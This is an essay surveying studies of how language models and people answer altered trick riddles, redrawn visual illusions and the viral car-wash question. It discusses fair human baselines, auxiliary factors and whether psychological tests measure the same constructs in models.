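A cleaner test compares the same model with thinking mode on and off, as Jang, Kim and colleagues did in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025). They wrote 80 trivial variants of ten classic puzzles. In one, based on the puzzle that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, the pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. These are the percentages of correct answers:

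| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Thinking mode made three of the models much worse and left the fourth unchanged. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, so even with thinking off they probably wrote out some reasoning. The comparison is therefore between short reasoning and the long reasoning that developers train models to do.

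The written reasoning shows how the extra length could hurt. A model would interpret the condition correctly, flag it as suspiciously simple, and then revert to the familiar problem. In the rabbit puzzle, one model reinterpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci numbers.

Jang and colleagues also altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short. Its score on the altered problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. A developer therefore cannot fix the errors on altered problems simply by shortening the model's reasoning, because the model needs long reasoning to solve the hard original problems.

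These models are from 2025, and 80 questions based on ten puzzles are a narrow sample. Still, the results show that we can't assume the models in the Princeton study would have caught up with people if they had been allowed to think, since some might have done worse.

### Whether expecting a trick is a mistake

Nearly every question about a cowboy who rides in on Friday has a trick in it. A reader who has seen hundreds of riddles, all with the trick intact, has good reason to expect another trick and might reasonably suspect that a small change in the wording is a mistake. On this view, the models' answers rested on a sound inference from earlier examples, and the experimenters wrote questions to make that inference fail.

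Fascendini and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that calling the behaviour pattern matching or rational inference makes no difference, because either way the models "do not evaluate problem content" to see whether a trick is needed.

The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the changed word is evidence too. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who ask about the cowboy mean the original riddle, and that one in 1,000 of those writes "Monday" by mistake. The hundredth person means the literal question and always writes "Monday". When "Monday" appears, the odds in favour of the literal question are:

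(0.01 × 1) / (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 10

Even a reader who very strongly expects a trick should therefore drop that expectation after taking in the word. If one person in 20 made the slip, the odds would be about five to one that the writer meant the original riddle, and it would be sensible to answer that one. These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how easily someone could have written the altered words by accident.

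A model that gives the original answer to an altered puzzle may have taken the change for a mistake, and for some puzzles that is quite plausible. One of the *PHANTOM RECALL* variants has three ants on the corners of a triangle who all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks for the probability that two collide. The answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude gave 3/4, the answer to the original, in which each ant picks a direction at random. One of them explained that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction". The phrase is so odd that a helpful person might have read it the same way. Jang and colleagues told a model outright that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model decided that this was a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. That is much harder to defend, because nobody would write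 such a sentence by accident.

They also tested whether suspected typos explained the failures by telling Qwen3-32B that the altered AIME problems contained no errors and should be followed as written. Its score rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% across three versions of this assurance. With thinking turned off, it scored 43.4%. The margins of error are about seven points, so the exact gains are uncertain, but distrust of the wording seems to explain some of the failures, though not all.

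The reply from Fascendini and colleagues is right that a good reason to expect a trick doesn't make the wrong answer right. Readers' good habits don't make two the right answer to the Moses question either. But the reply goes too far in concluding that models don't evaluate content. The models looked for a hidden meaning in 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. Those figures would have been the same if the models had responded only to the look of a riddle. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a hidden meaning in only about 3% of the altered riddles. A more accurate conclusion is that most of these models took the content into account but gave too much weight to familiarity.

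The errors also do not show that the model lacks an ability. A model that can solve competition mathematics can count from Friday to Monday. It fails to use an ability it has, like a person who knows that Noah built the ark but answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard.

### Pictures that only look like illusions

The idea of removing the trick from riddles came partly from work on pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which the lines really were of very different lengths, and he removed the trick from nine other famous illusions too. For example, he replaced the picture that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He showed the pictures to eight models that can process images.

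GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the strongest of the eight models, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of the pictures. That wording is misleading, which makes it a harsher test than the plain question. But the same models also reported illusions in some simple control pictures that Ullman had included only to check that they could see. The other five models did poorly throughout, so their errors are hard to interpret. Ullman tested no people because he reasonably assumed that nobody would mistake an ordinary picture of a duck for an illusion, though he concedes that someone who knows the famous pictures might glance at an altered one and call it an illusion.

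A model that calls two unequal lines equal may be remembering the illusion or failing to see the difference. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated these explanations by making a second set of images without the arrowheads and other elements that create the illusions. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the classic images and 4.5% on versions altered to reverse the right answer. On the plain images, the same alteration lowered its score from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore missed many real differences even when nothing resembled an illusion, but its score fell about twice as far when the images did resemble one. For the Qwen models, the fall was larger on the plain images, which suggests that their errors came more from poor vision than from memory.

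Newer models detect such differences better but still give the illusion answer to some figures that have been redrawn to remove the illusion. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions without the elements that cause the effect. In plain images with a real 10% difference in length, size or brightness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the right side at least 99% of the time, as did Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking mode on. Yet both models gave the illusion answer to the redrawn versions of four other figures at least 90% of the time. For example, they said that the redrawn Ouchi pattern was moving. The original is a black-and-white design whose centre seems to drift. Thinking mode did not help with these four. Watanabe had no human participants either, so the claim that people would see no motion in the redrawn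 figures rests on earlier research into what causes each illusion.

### Questions that tests for people leave out

Psychologists studying human error keep the questions that people get wrong. Most students would have correctly answered the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, so published collections of trick questions contain very few like it. A model can therefore do well on all of these collections and still have a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved almost every original riddle but only about a third of the altered ones.

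The defence that people fail too is also weaker here, because most people who didn't know the riddles got the altered versions right. Anyone using it to defend Claude Opus 4.6 would have to point to the minority who failed, or to people who know the original riddles, who haven't been tested.

The cognitive reflection test can be altered in the same way, and *Misguided Attention* includes several attempts. In one, a pond has two lotus flowers on day 1, gains two every day and is full on day 40. It then holds 80 flowers, so it was half full on day 20. A person who carelessly halves the number of days, which is the usual mistake on the lily pad problem, now gets the right answer. A model that has learned to subtract one day says 39. In another, 50 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100. Each widget takes 50 minutes of machine time:

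(50 × 5) / 5 = 50
(100 × 50) / 100 = 50 minutes

People who get the original problem wrong usually answer 100 minutes, and its famous correct answer is 5 minutes. Both are wrong for this version, so a wrong answer gives some indication of which habit produced it.

Collections like this have the opposite bias from the psychologists' tests. Contributors to *Misguided Attention* send in only altered riddles that they have seen models get wrong, so a low score there does not show how often a model misreads ordinary requests.

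## Fair comparison: the car-wash question

In the Princeton riddle study, people had pen, paper and as much time as they liked, while the models had to answer immediately. Such mismatches are common in comparisons of people with models, and they can change which does better. The car-wash question, a trick question from February 2026, is a useful case because several groups have put it to models in different ways and a company has put it to 10,000 people.

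The question is "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The tempting wrong answer is to walk, because 50 metres is a short distance. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that a user of the social network Mastodon put the question to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk.

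### A test of 53 models and a poll of 10,000 people

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) describes a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. The article is Opper's report on its own test and recommends its products as a remedy for such failures, so the company had some interest in a poor result. But Opper published every answer, so others can check the counts.

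Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field for its reasoning. When Opper asked each model once, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". When it asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 never chose it. Of the 530 answers in the second round, 106 (20%) were right.

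Some of the right answers in the first round were weak evidence of sound reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them would pollute more than the car. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time.

Defenders of the models replied that people would fail too, so Opper had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose drive. Wunderlich writes that 48 of the 53 models did worse than this, but seven models in the article's own list scored above 71.5%, which leaves 46. GPT-5 is one of the 46, with seven right answers in ten runs. Ten runs are far too few to distinguish 70% from 71.5%, since a model with that record could plausibly have a true rate from 40% to 89%.

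Wunderlich also says that GPT-5 answered about as reliably as the average human. The poll can't show that, because each person answered only once. The result would be the same if 71.5% of people always said drive and the rest always said walk, or if everyone said drive 71.5% of the time. People would be perfectly consistent in the first case and quite unreliable in the second.

### Who answered the poll, and what they were asked

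Rapidata's respondents are users of phone apps such as Duolingo who choose to answer a few questions instead of watching an advertisement, according to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*. They are unpaid and live all over the world. Wunderlich doesn't give the ages, countries or first languages of the 10,000 respondents, and describes them as having had "two buttons and no time to think". Respondents who want to get back to their app have little reason to think hard about the car-wash question.

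The company has published a rough measure of how careful such people are. In *Rapidata vs. Prolific* (Teikari, 2026), it gave 300 easy questions to its own respondents and to people on Prolific, a site that pays participants. Each question asked which of two pictures matched a line of text. Rapidata's respondents got 91.6% right and Prolific's 98.0%. Suppose that all of the errors came from people who chose at random. Half of them would have been right by luck, so an error rate of 8.4% means that 16.8% were guessing. If the same share guessed in the car-wash poll, the proportion x of attentive people who said drive is:

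0.715 = 0.832x + 0.168 × 0.5
x ≈ 0.76

On these assumptions, about a quarter of the people who were paying attention still said "walk". This figure is only a guide because matching pictures is a different task, but ordinary carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

Some people may have understood the question differently. Nobody who plans to drive through a car wash needs to ask how to get there. A listener who takes the question as sincere may therefore assume that walking makes sense for some reason, perhaps because the car is already there. Hertwig and Gigerenzer explained many answers to the Linda problem in much the same way. The wording does not say where the car is, or even that the person will wash it at the car wash, and respondents had only two buttons, so they could not ask for these details.

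The same excuse could apply to models, but the reasons they wrote seldom support it. In the answers that Opper published, those reasons are mostly about fuel, parking and exercise. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would "allow you to easily transport your car to the car wash location". Claude Opus 4.1 gave a better answer, noting several times that the person would have to drive the car there anyway and suggesting walking over first to look at the place or pay. This plan is odd but coherent, and a scorer who sees only the word "walk" cannot distinguish it from Haiku's answer.

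### Ignoring the car, or giving it too little weight

A model that says "walk" may have ignored the car, or it may have considered the car and let the short distance outweigh it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these possibilities by varying the distance and the purpose of the trip. They asked seven openly available models about a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They also asked about a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. For each question they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

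s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. If a model ignored the car, its car-wash score would equal its coffee-shop score at each distance. If it treated the car as decisive, its car-wash score would be negative and about the same at every distance.

In every model, the score, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of walking, fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, but it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for a coffee shop and 4.9 for a car wash, which correspond to odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1. The car made a large difference, but the model favoured driving to the car wash only at distances of 2 kilometres or more. Six of the seven models gave the car some weight but not enough.

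The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score still fell as the distance grew, so it was not treating the car as decisive. It only slightly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away (s = 0.9), so a small shift towards driving was enough to make it prefer driving to the car wash. Someone who saw only its car-wash answers would have concluded that it had understood the problem.

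Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions to catch this kind of success. One version in each pair has an unstated requirement that a small edit removes. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which needs a vehicle to move, with a lamp, which a person can carry. The pairs work like the altered riddles, except that neither version is famous. Trained raters, paid $35 an hour, chose the better option or answered "both", "depends" or "neither". The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version.

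In July 2026 they gave the pairs to ten models, seven times each. The table shows how often five of those models, and the raters, chose the more demanding option, such as driving. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Requirement present (%) | Requirement removed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
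| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

A model that always chose the demanding option would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the last. All ten models chose that option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real requirement, so a test with only the trick versions would have made each of them look better than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on those versions but ranked fourth of the ten on the difference.

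Nine models did worse than the raters on this measure, but the raters' score is somewhat too high because their own answers decided which questions stayed in. Their score is also far above the 71.5% in the poll. That gap has no single cause, since the questions differ, but trained raters who could answer "depends" are a very different human baseline from poll respondents who were waiting to resume a game.

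Questions most like the original, where something has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models together got 73% of these right, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. There were only 16 such questions, so these figures could change a lot with a different set.

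### Instructions that moved a model between 0% and 100%

Jo, who develops the interview-coaching program InterviewMate, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question under different instructions, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 runs per condition. With no instructions, the model never said to drive. Telling it that it was an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo added details about the user, including that the car was in the driveway, it said to drive 30% of the time. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before recommending anything, it said to drive 85% of the time. With all the additions together, it said to drive every time.

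Jo thinks naming the task made the difference. In all 17 successes with the four steps alone, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there.

The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same short instructions, and it was right in all 100 runs. When the four steps were part of InterviewMate's real instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 30% with another. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. But the long instructions also told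 the model to speak as a candidate in a job interview, so the order of answer and reasoning may not be the only cause.

The 0% and 100% scores each measure the model with a particular set of instructions, so neither is a score for the model alone. The successes suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge. Another of Jo's results also suggests this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said "walk" without any instructions, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and it corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up question is a strong hint.

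Jo did not ask a control question, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Instructions that make a model say "drive" more often might do so even when walking would be fine. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three kinds of instruction on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the two versions of a question apart, by four points. A fourth instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It barely changed how often DeepSeek R1 was right when the requirement was real, but made it needlessly choose the demanding option 31 points more often. Jo's observation about the task statements suggests that Claude was doing more than favoring "drive", but a gift-card version would have tested this more directly.

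### Results for newer models

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers that hide the obstacle by making the task look like a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, spotting the problem and declining to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and the weakest of the 12 models, MiniMax-M2.7, in 8.8%.

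The researchers rewrote the requests until a strong model failed them and kept the ones it failed, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use and can't sensibly be compared with the 71.5% from the poll. GLM-5.1 noticed the obstacle but still went along with the request in 44% of cases. Models that had failed could also often supply the missing fact when the researchers asked about it without the distracting task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have.

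DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first among the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, ahead of the human raters, but it avoided only 14.4% of these traps. Li and colleagues gave it two options, one of them right. To avoid these traps, it had to object to the request itself, on questions chosen because a model had failed them. Either result alone would give a badly mistaken idea of the model.

Contamination has made newer results on the car-wash question hard to interpret. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means* that the question no longer works because "It's been learned." In a later vote that Opper held among models, one model mentioned in its reply which models pass the test. The reply had numbered references, so the model may have found the answer through a web search.

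Yet chorrocks reports in *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026) that most models still failed a variant of the question in May. The variant mentions that the car is dirty and the carwash is 100 feet away, but leaves out that the person wants to wash the car, so it is more ambiguous than the original. Following the method in *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks recorded one run for each model and setting on a given date. The change in Sonar's answer shows how little one run can establish. Developers have released stronger models since all of these tests, and the results do not show how those models would do.

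### Auxiliary factors

An auxiliary factor is something other than the ability being tested that lowers a score. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds in language models:

- Auxiliary task demands are things the test requires in addition to the ability, such as an unfamiliar way of answering.
- Computational bottlenecks leave the model too little processing before it answers.
- Mechanistic interference occurs when another process inside the model disrupts the one that would have produced the right answer, much as a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude.

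Their example of a task demand comes from Hu and Frank (2024), who studied whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. One method showed a model both sentences and told it to reply with the number of the better one. The other compared the probabilities the model gave to each sentence, and this often produced better results. Replying "1" or "2" requires judging grammar, not just using it correctly. Young children who speak well might fail that test too.

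The way researchers obtained answers may also have affected results on the car-wash question. Li and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability in every phrasing, but in Opper's test it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs. The tests also differed in distance, wording and the reasoning field, so the answer format may not explain the gap. Still, the model looks like one of the best or one of the worst depending on which test a reader sees.

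Opper's results also contain some evidence of a bottleneck. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right in eight of ten runs, and the non-reasoning version was never right. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, told IBM Think that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. That explains only some of the results, since Kimi K2 Thinking was right in two of ten runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time.

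The habit of recommending a walk for short distances looks like interference. Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary factor to be independent of the ability under test, so whether the habit counts as auxiliary depends on what the question is meant to measure. If the ability is knowing that a car must be present to be washed, the influence of "50 meters" is auxiliary, and many of the models that failed have the ability. If the ability is noticing an unstated requirement when something else attracts attention, then avoiding that influence is part of the ability, and a model that repeatedly fails to do so is weak at it. Much of the argument about the car-wash question seems to be a disagreement about which of these abilities it measures.

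### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should get the same wording, the same options and comparable instructions. Millière and Rathkopf show why with research on nested sentences, in which a verb has to agree with a distant noun, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest of these better than language models. But Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

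Researchers also need to report who the participants were, how they were recruited and what they stood to gain from a right answer. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a human baseline reflects people's ability or their effort.

A model should answer each question many times. By common statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 290 runs of each of two models to tell a true success rate of 70% from one of 80%. Repetition makes the estimate for one question more precise but doesn't show how a model would do on others, so researchers should also test several phrasings. Qwen3-8B failed all six phrasings of the car-wash question that Li and colleagues used, but passed four of six about driving to a tyre shop to replace a flat tyre. Across 19 other scenarios, the average accuracy of 14 models rose from 70% to 84% as the researchers weakened the misleading detail. Setting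 the distance to the car wash at 50 metres rather than 3 kilometres therefore affects how hard the question is.

Both people and models should also answer a control question without the trick. Opper's poll did not include one, so nobody knows how many of the 71.5% would have said "drive" whatever the errand. Controls need careful marking. When Li and colleagues gave a model acting as judge the requirement from the trick version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the controls as wrong. It made no such mistakes when given only the question and the right answer.

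Finally, a report should state whether thinking mode was on, how much the model could write before answering, and how long people had to answer. Opper used each provider's default settings, which differ between models. It also required every model to give a reason, while the people in the poll only had to tap a button.

### When identical conditions are unfair

Testing people and models under exactly the same conditions would sometimes make a comparison less fair. A person in a laboratory knows it is an experiment, can ask what to do and gets used to the task after a few questions. A model that sees each question in a new conversation has none of these advantages. The examples Lampinen gave the models differed from the training people had received, but they served a similar purpose.

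Examples can teach a model the answer as well as the task. Solved examples raised the score of OpenAI's davinci-003 on bat-and-ball questions from 0% to 78%, probably by showing it a shortcut. A cautious researcher would choose examples that explain the format without revealing the method, then use control questions to check whether the model had learned more than the format.

A dispute about letter puzzles shows that the same requirement can be harder for models than for people. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat people on them. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models' scores dropped. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which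 models do badly unless they can run a computer program. People have to count too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

Millière and Rathkopf use the case to argue that a demand that is trivial for people may be a serious obstacle for a model. This is plausible, but defenders could use the argument to excuse almost any failure by calling whatever the model does badly an auxiliary demand. The claim should be tested by giving the model help with counting that does not also solve the analogy, and checking whether its score recovers.

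Equal treatment matters less to someone who wants to know whether a model will work in a particular product. Jo's 100% shows what Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do with clear instructions, but InterviewMate's customers would have used the model with the 60-line prompt, so the relevant scores for them were 0% and 30%.

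## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A person and a language model who answer the same questions under fair conditions and get the same score may still differ in the ability that psychologists built the test to measure. Psychologists face this problem when they compare groups of people and have a way to check for it, but researchers who give human tests to models seldom use it.

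### How a score gets its meaning

Extraversion and reasoning ability are constructs, which psychologists can't observe directly and have to infer from people's answers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a personality questionnaire. Psychologists decide which traits they think explain people's behaviour, write statements that each trait should affect, and collect answers from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then estimate how strongly each statement depends on each trait, drop the statements that don't work, and test the rest on new people.

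A common model of an answer is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the person's answer to item i, and ξ is their level of the trait, on a scale where 0 is average. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer for an average person. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises with each unit of the trait, and the error εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer.

Suppose an item on a five-point scale has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.6. A person one unit above average on the trait should answer about 3.6. But a language model that tends to agree with whatever it reads might have an intercept of 3.6. It would then give the same answer with only an average level of the trait, and anyone who interpreted that answer as they would a person's would overestimate the model's level.

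A test has measurement invariance when this cannot happen. In symbols, for every level y of the trait and every group g:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

If a test measures the same trait in two groups, then once you know a responder's level of that trait, knowing their group should not help you predict their answers. Psychologists often use this condition to check whether a test is biased, for example against women or people taking it in a second language.

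Invariance is part of construct validity, which is the strength of the case for reading a score as a measure of a construct. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test, so a new kind of test-taker requires a new argument. Evidence can come from the content of the questions, how test-takers reach their answers, the pattern of answers across items, what else the scores predict, and the consequences of using them. For the CRT, the crossed-out 10s in Frederick's margins are evidence about how people reach their answers, but not about how a model does.

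### Equal totals, opposite profiles

A single score can be misleading. In the Princeton riddle experiment, people scored 65.8% and models 67.9% overall, but people did better on the altered riddles and models did better on the originals.

The tie depended on using equal numbers of original and altered riddles. The models would have scored higher, 73.5% to 60.5%, with two original riddles for every altered one, and people would have scored higher, 70.5% to 62.1%, with that ratio reversed.

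A simple model for right-or-wrong questions shows why one ability cannot explain these results. It gives each responder an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and relates them to the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

If you subtract this quantity for the original riddles from the same quantity for the altered ones, θ cancels. What remains is how much harder the originals are, which should be the same for everyone:

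People: log(0.805 / 0.195) − log(0.505 / 0.495) ≈ 1.40
Models: log(0.507 / 0.493) − log(0.849 / 0.151) ≈ −1.70

The original riddles were harder for people and easier for models, and no value of θ can account for both results. This calculation is rough because it treats each group as a single responder. Fascendini and colleagues used a regression that allowed for differences between riddles and between responders, and found a larger gap, 3.85 instead of 3.10.

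They conclude that "aggregate accuracy can obscure different underlying processes", which is true, but reporting two scores would not fully solve the problem, because an original riddle probably tests insight in someone who has never heard it and partly tests memory in a model that can recite it. One profile also doesn't fit all models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of all the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3.1 answered 58.5%, so the average of the nine models describes neither.

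### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to ascribe human traits to AI. Their first premise is that a score has meaning only for the population on which psychologists calibrated the test. A young child could take the SAT and get a score, but it would not mean what the same score means for a seventeen-year-old.

Language models do not belong to any of these populations, so the loadings may not carry over. For example, Sühr and colleagues use the statement that one "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

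This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human loading comes from differences between people, while GPT-4's comes from differences between runs of one model. If one very inventive person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the loading might also be low, because that person's inventiveness would hardly change. GPT-4's answers also varied so little that Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 statements from the analysis. They concede that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that other ways of varying the answers, such as giving the model different personas, did not produce invariance either.

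Models also differ from each other. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examined four models that simulated individual people's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire. When all four received the same kind of demographic information, the loadings of 16 to 22 items differed significantly between any two models.

The trait itself may also not carry over to a model. Human personality traits summarise behaviour shaped by bodies and social life, and a model's behaviour may vary in other ways. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died, because a robot has no heartbeat.

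Researchers sometimes try to get around these problems by showing that a model's average scores resemble people's. Sühr and colleagues reply that such a resemblance is easy to produce without the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores on the five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. Questionnaires also include reversed statements, such as "is quiet" for extraversion, and scorers subtract those answers from 6. A program that answers 4 to everything therefore gets 4 on half of a balanced questionnaire and 2 on the other half:

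(4 + (6 − 4)) / 2 = 3

The program's result is within the human range, although the program has no personality. If the averages had differed, a researcher could have said that the model had a different personality, so the comparison could not have shown that it had none.

Matching lure rates are weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in people and machines. When Claude Sonnet 5 played characters, its overall rate matched the human rate on one set of CRT-style questions, but most of the characters fell for nearly every trick or none.

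Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's test score supports a claim about a human trait only if researchers have first shown that the test works the same way for models. This is convincing for personality tests. It also applies to trick questions used to judge how "reflective" a model is, because the evidence linking the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to a habit of reflection comes from research on people.

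### Scores that need no human trait

Many claims about performance on trick questions are not about an underlying trait. For example, ChatGPT-4 answered 96% of one set of CRT questions correctly, whether or not it has anything like a human disposition to reflect. Someone who only wants to know how often it gets such questions right doesn't need to show that the test measures the same trait in the same way in people and machines (measurement invariance).

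Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are useful for ranking. They cite research in which image-recognition systems kept their order on new versions of two well-known tests, even though their accuracy changed. But such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a comparison between models and people may not carry over from one task to another.

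Even a simple total score involves a decision about how much each subject counts. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry. Further training on legal questions would raise a model's total, but Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say this had increased its general intelligence.

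A total score alone is also less useful for a model than for a person because it predicts less about other things. A person who passes a bar exam very probably knows that lawyers may not invent cases, but we can't assume the same of a model that passes. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. Nothing suggests that exam results had misled these lawyers, but the case shows that a model with legal knowledge can still invent cases, which people with that knowledge usually don't do.

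### Testing invariance instead of assuming it

A defender of human tests can reply that researchers should check for invariance rather than assume it is present or absent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets out what such a check requires. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts.

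Researchers need scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on an ordered scale, before they compare averages. For example, the model that agrees with everything could have exactly the human loading, so the item would pass the metric check, but the model's average would still be 0.6 too high.

Ability tests can go wrong in a similar way. Lin describes a study by Strachan and colleagues that used stories about a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 70B did better than both people and GPT-4 at recognising that the speaker had not known. But when the researchers added stories in which the speaker probably had known, Llama failed to tell the difference and was biased towards saying that people didn't know. GPT-4 did badly when asked "Did they know?" but well when asked which was more likely, so it seems to have had more of the ability than Llama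 but avoided giving a definite answer.

Researchers could check whether a set of trick questions measures the same thing in people and models by giving it to many of each and testing whether a person and a model of equal ability are equally likely to get each question right. A question's difficulty often seems to differ between the two groups. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. It also cites work in which smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones.

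However, it is unclear what "many models" should mean. Sühr and colleagues point out that an online leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but that many were versions of a few originals. Researchers also disagree about whether one model is an individual or a population. A representative sample might be out of date within months, so invariance shown for one generation of models would need to be checked again for the next.

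### Evidence of validity in models

Some researchers report that human questionnaires work on models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations. The statements measure how useful and easy to use people find the recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon. Each model answered 500 times, and 248 people took the same survey.

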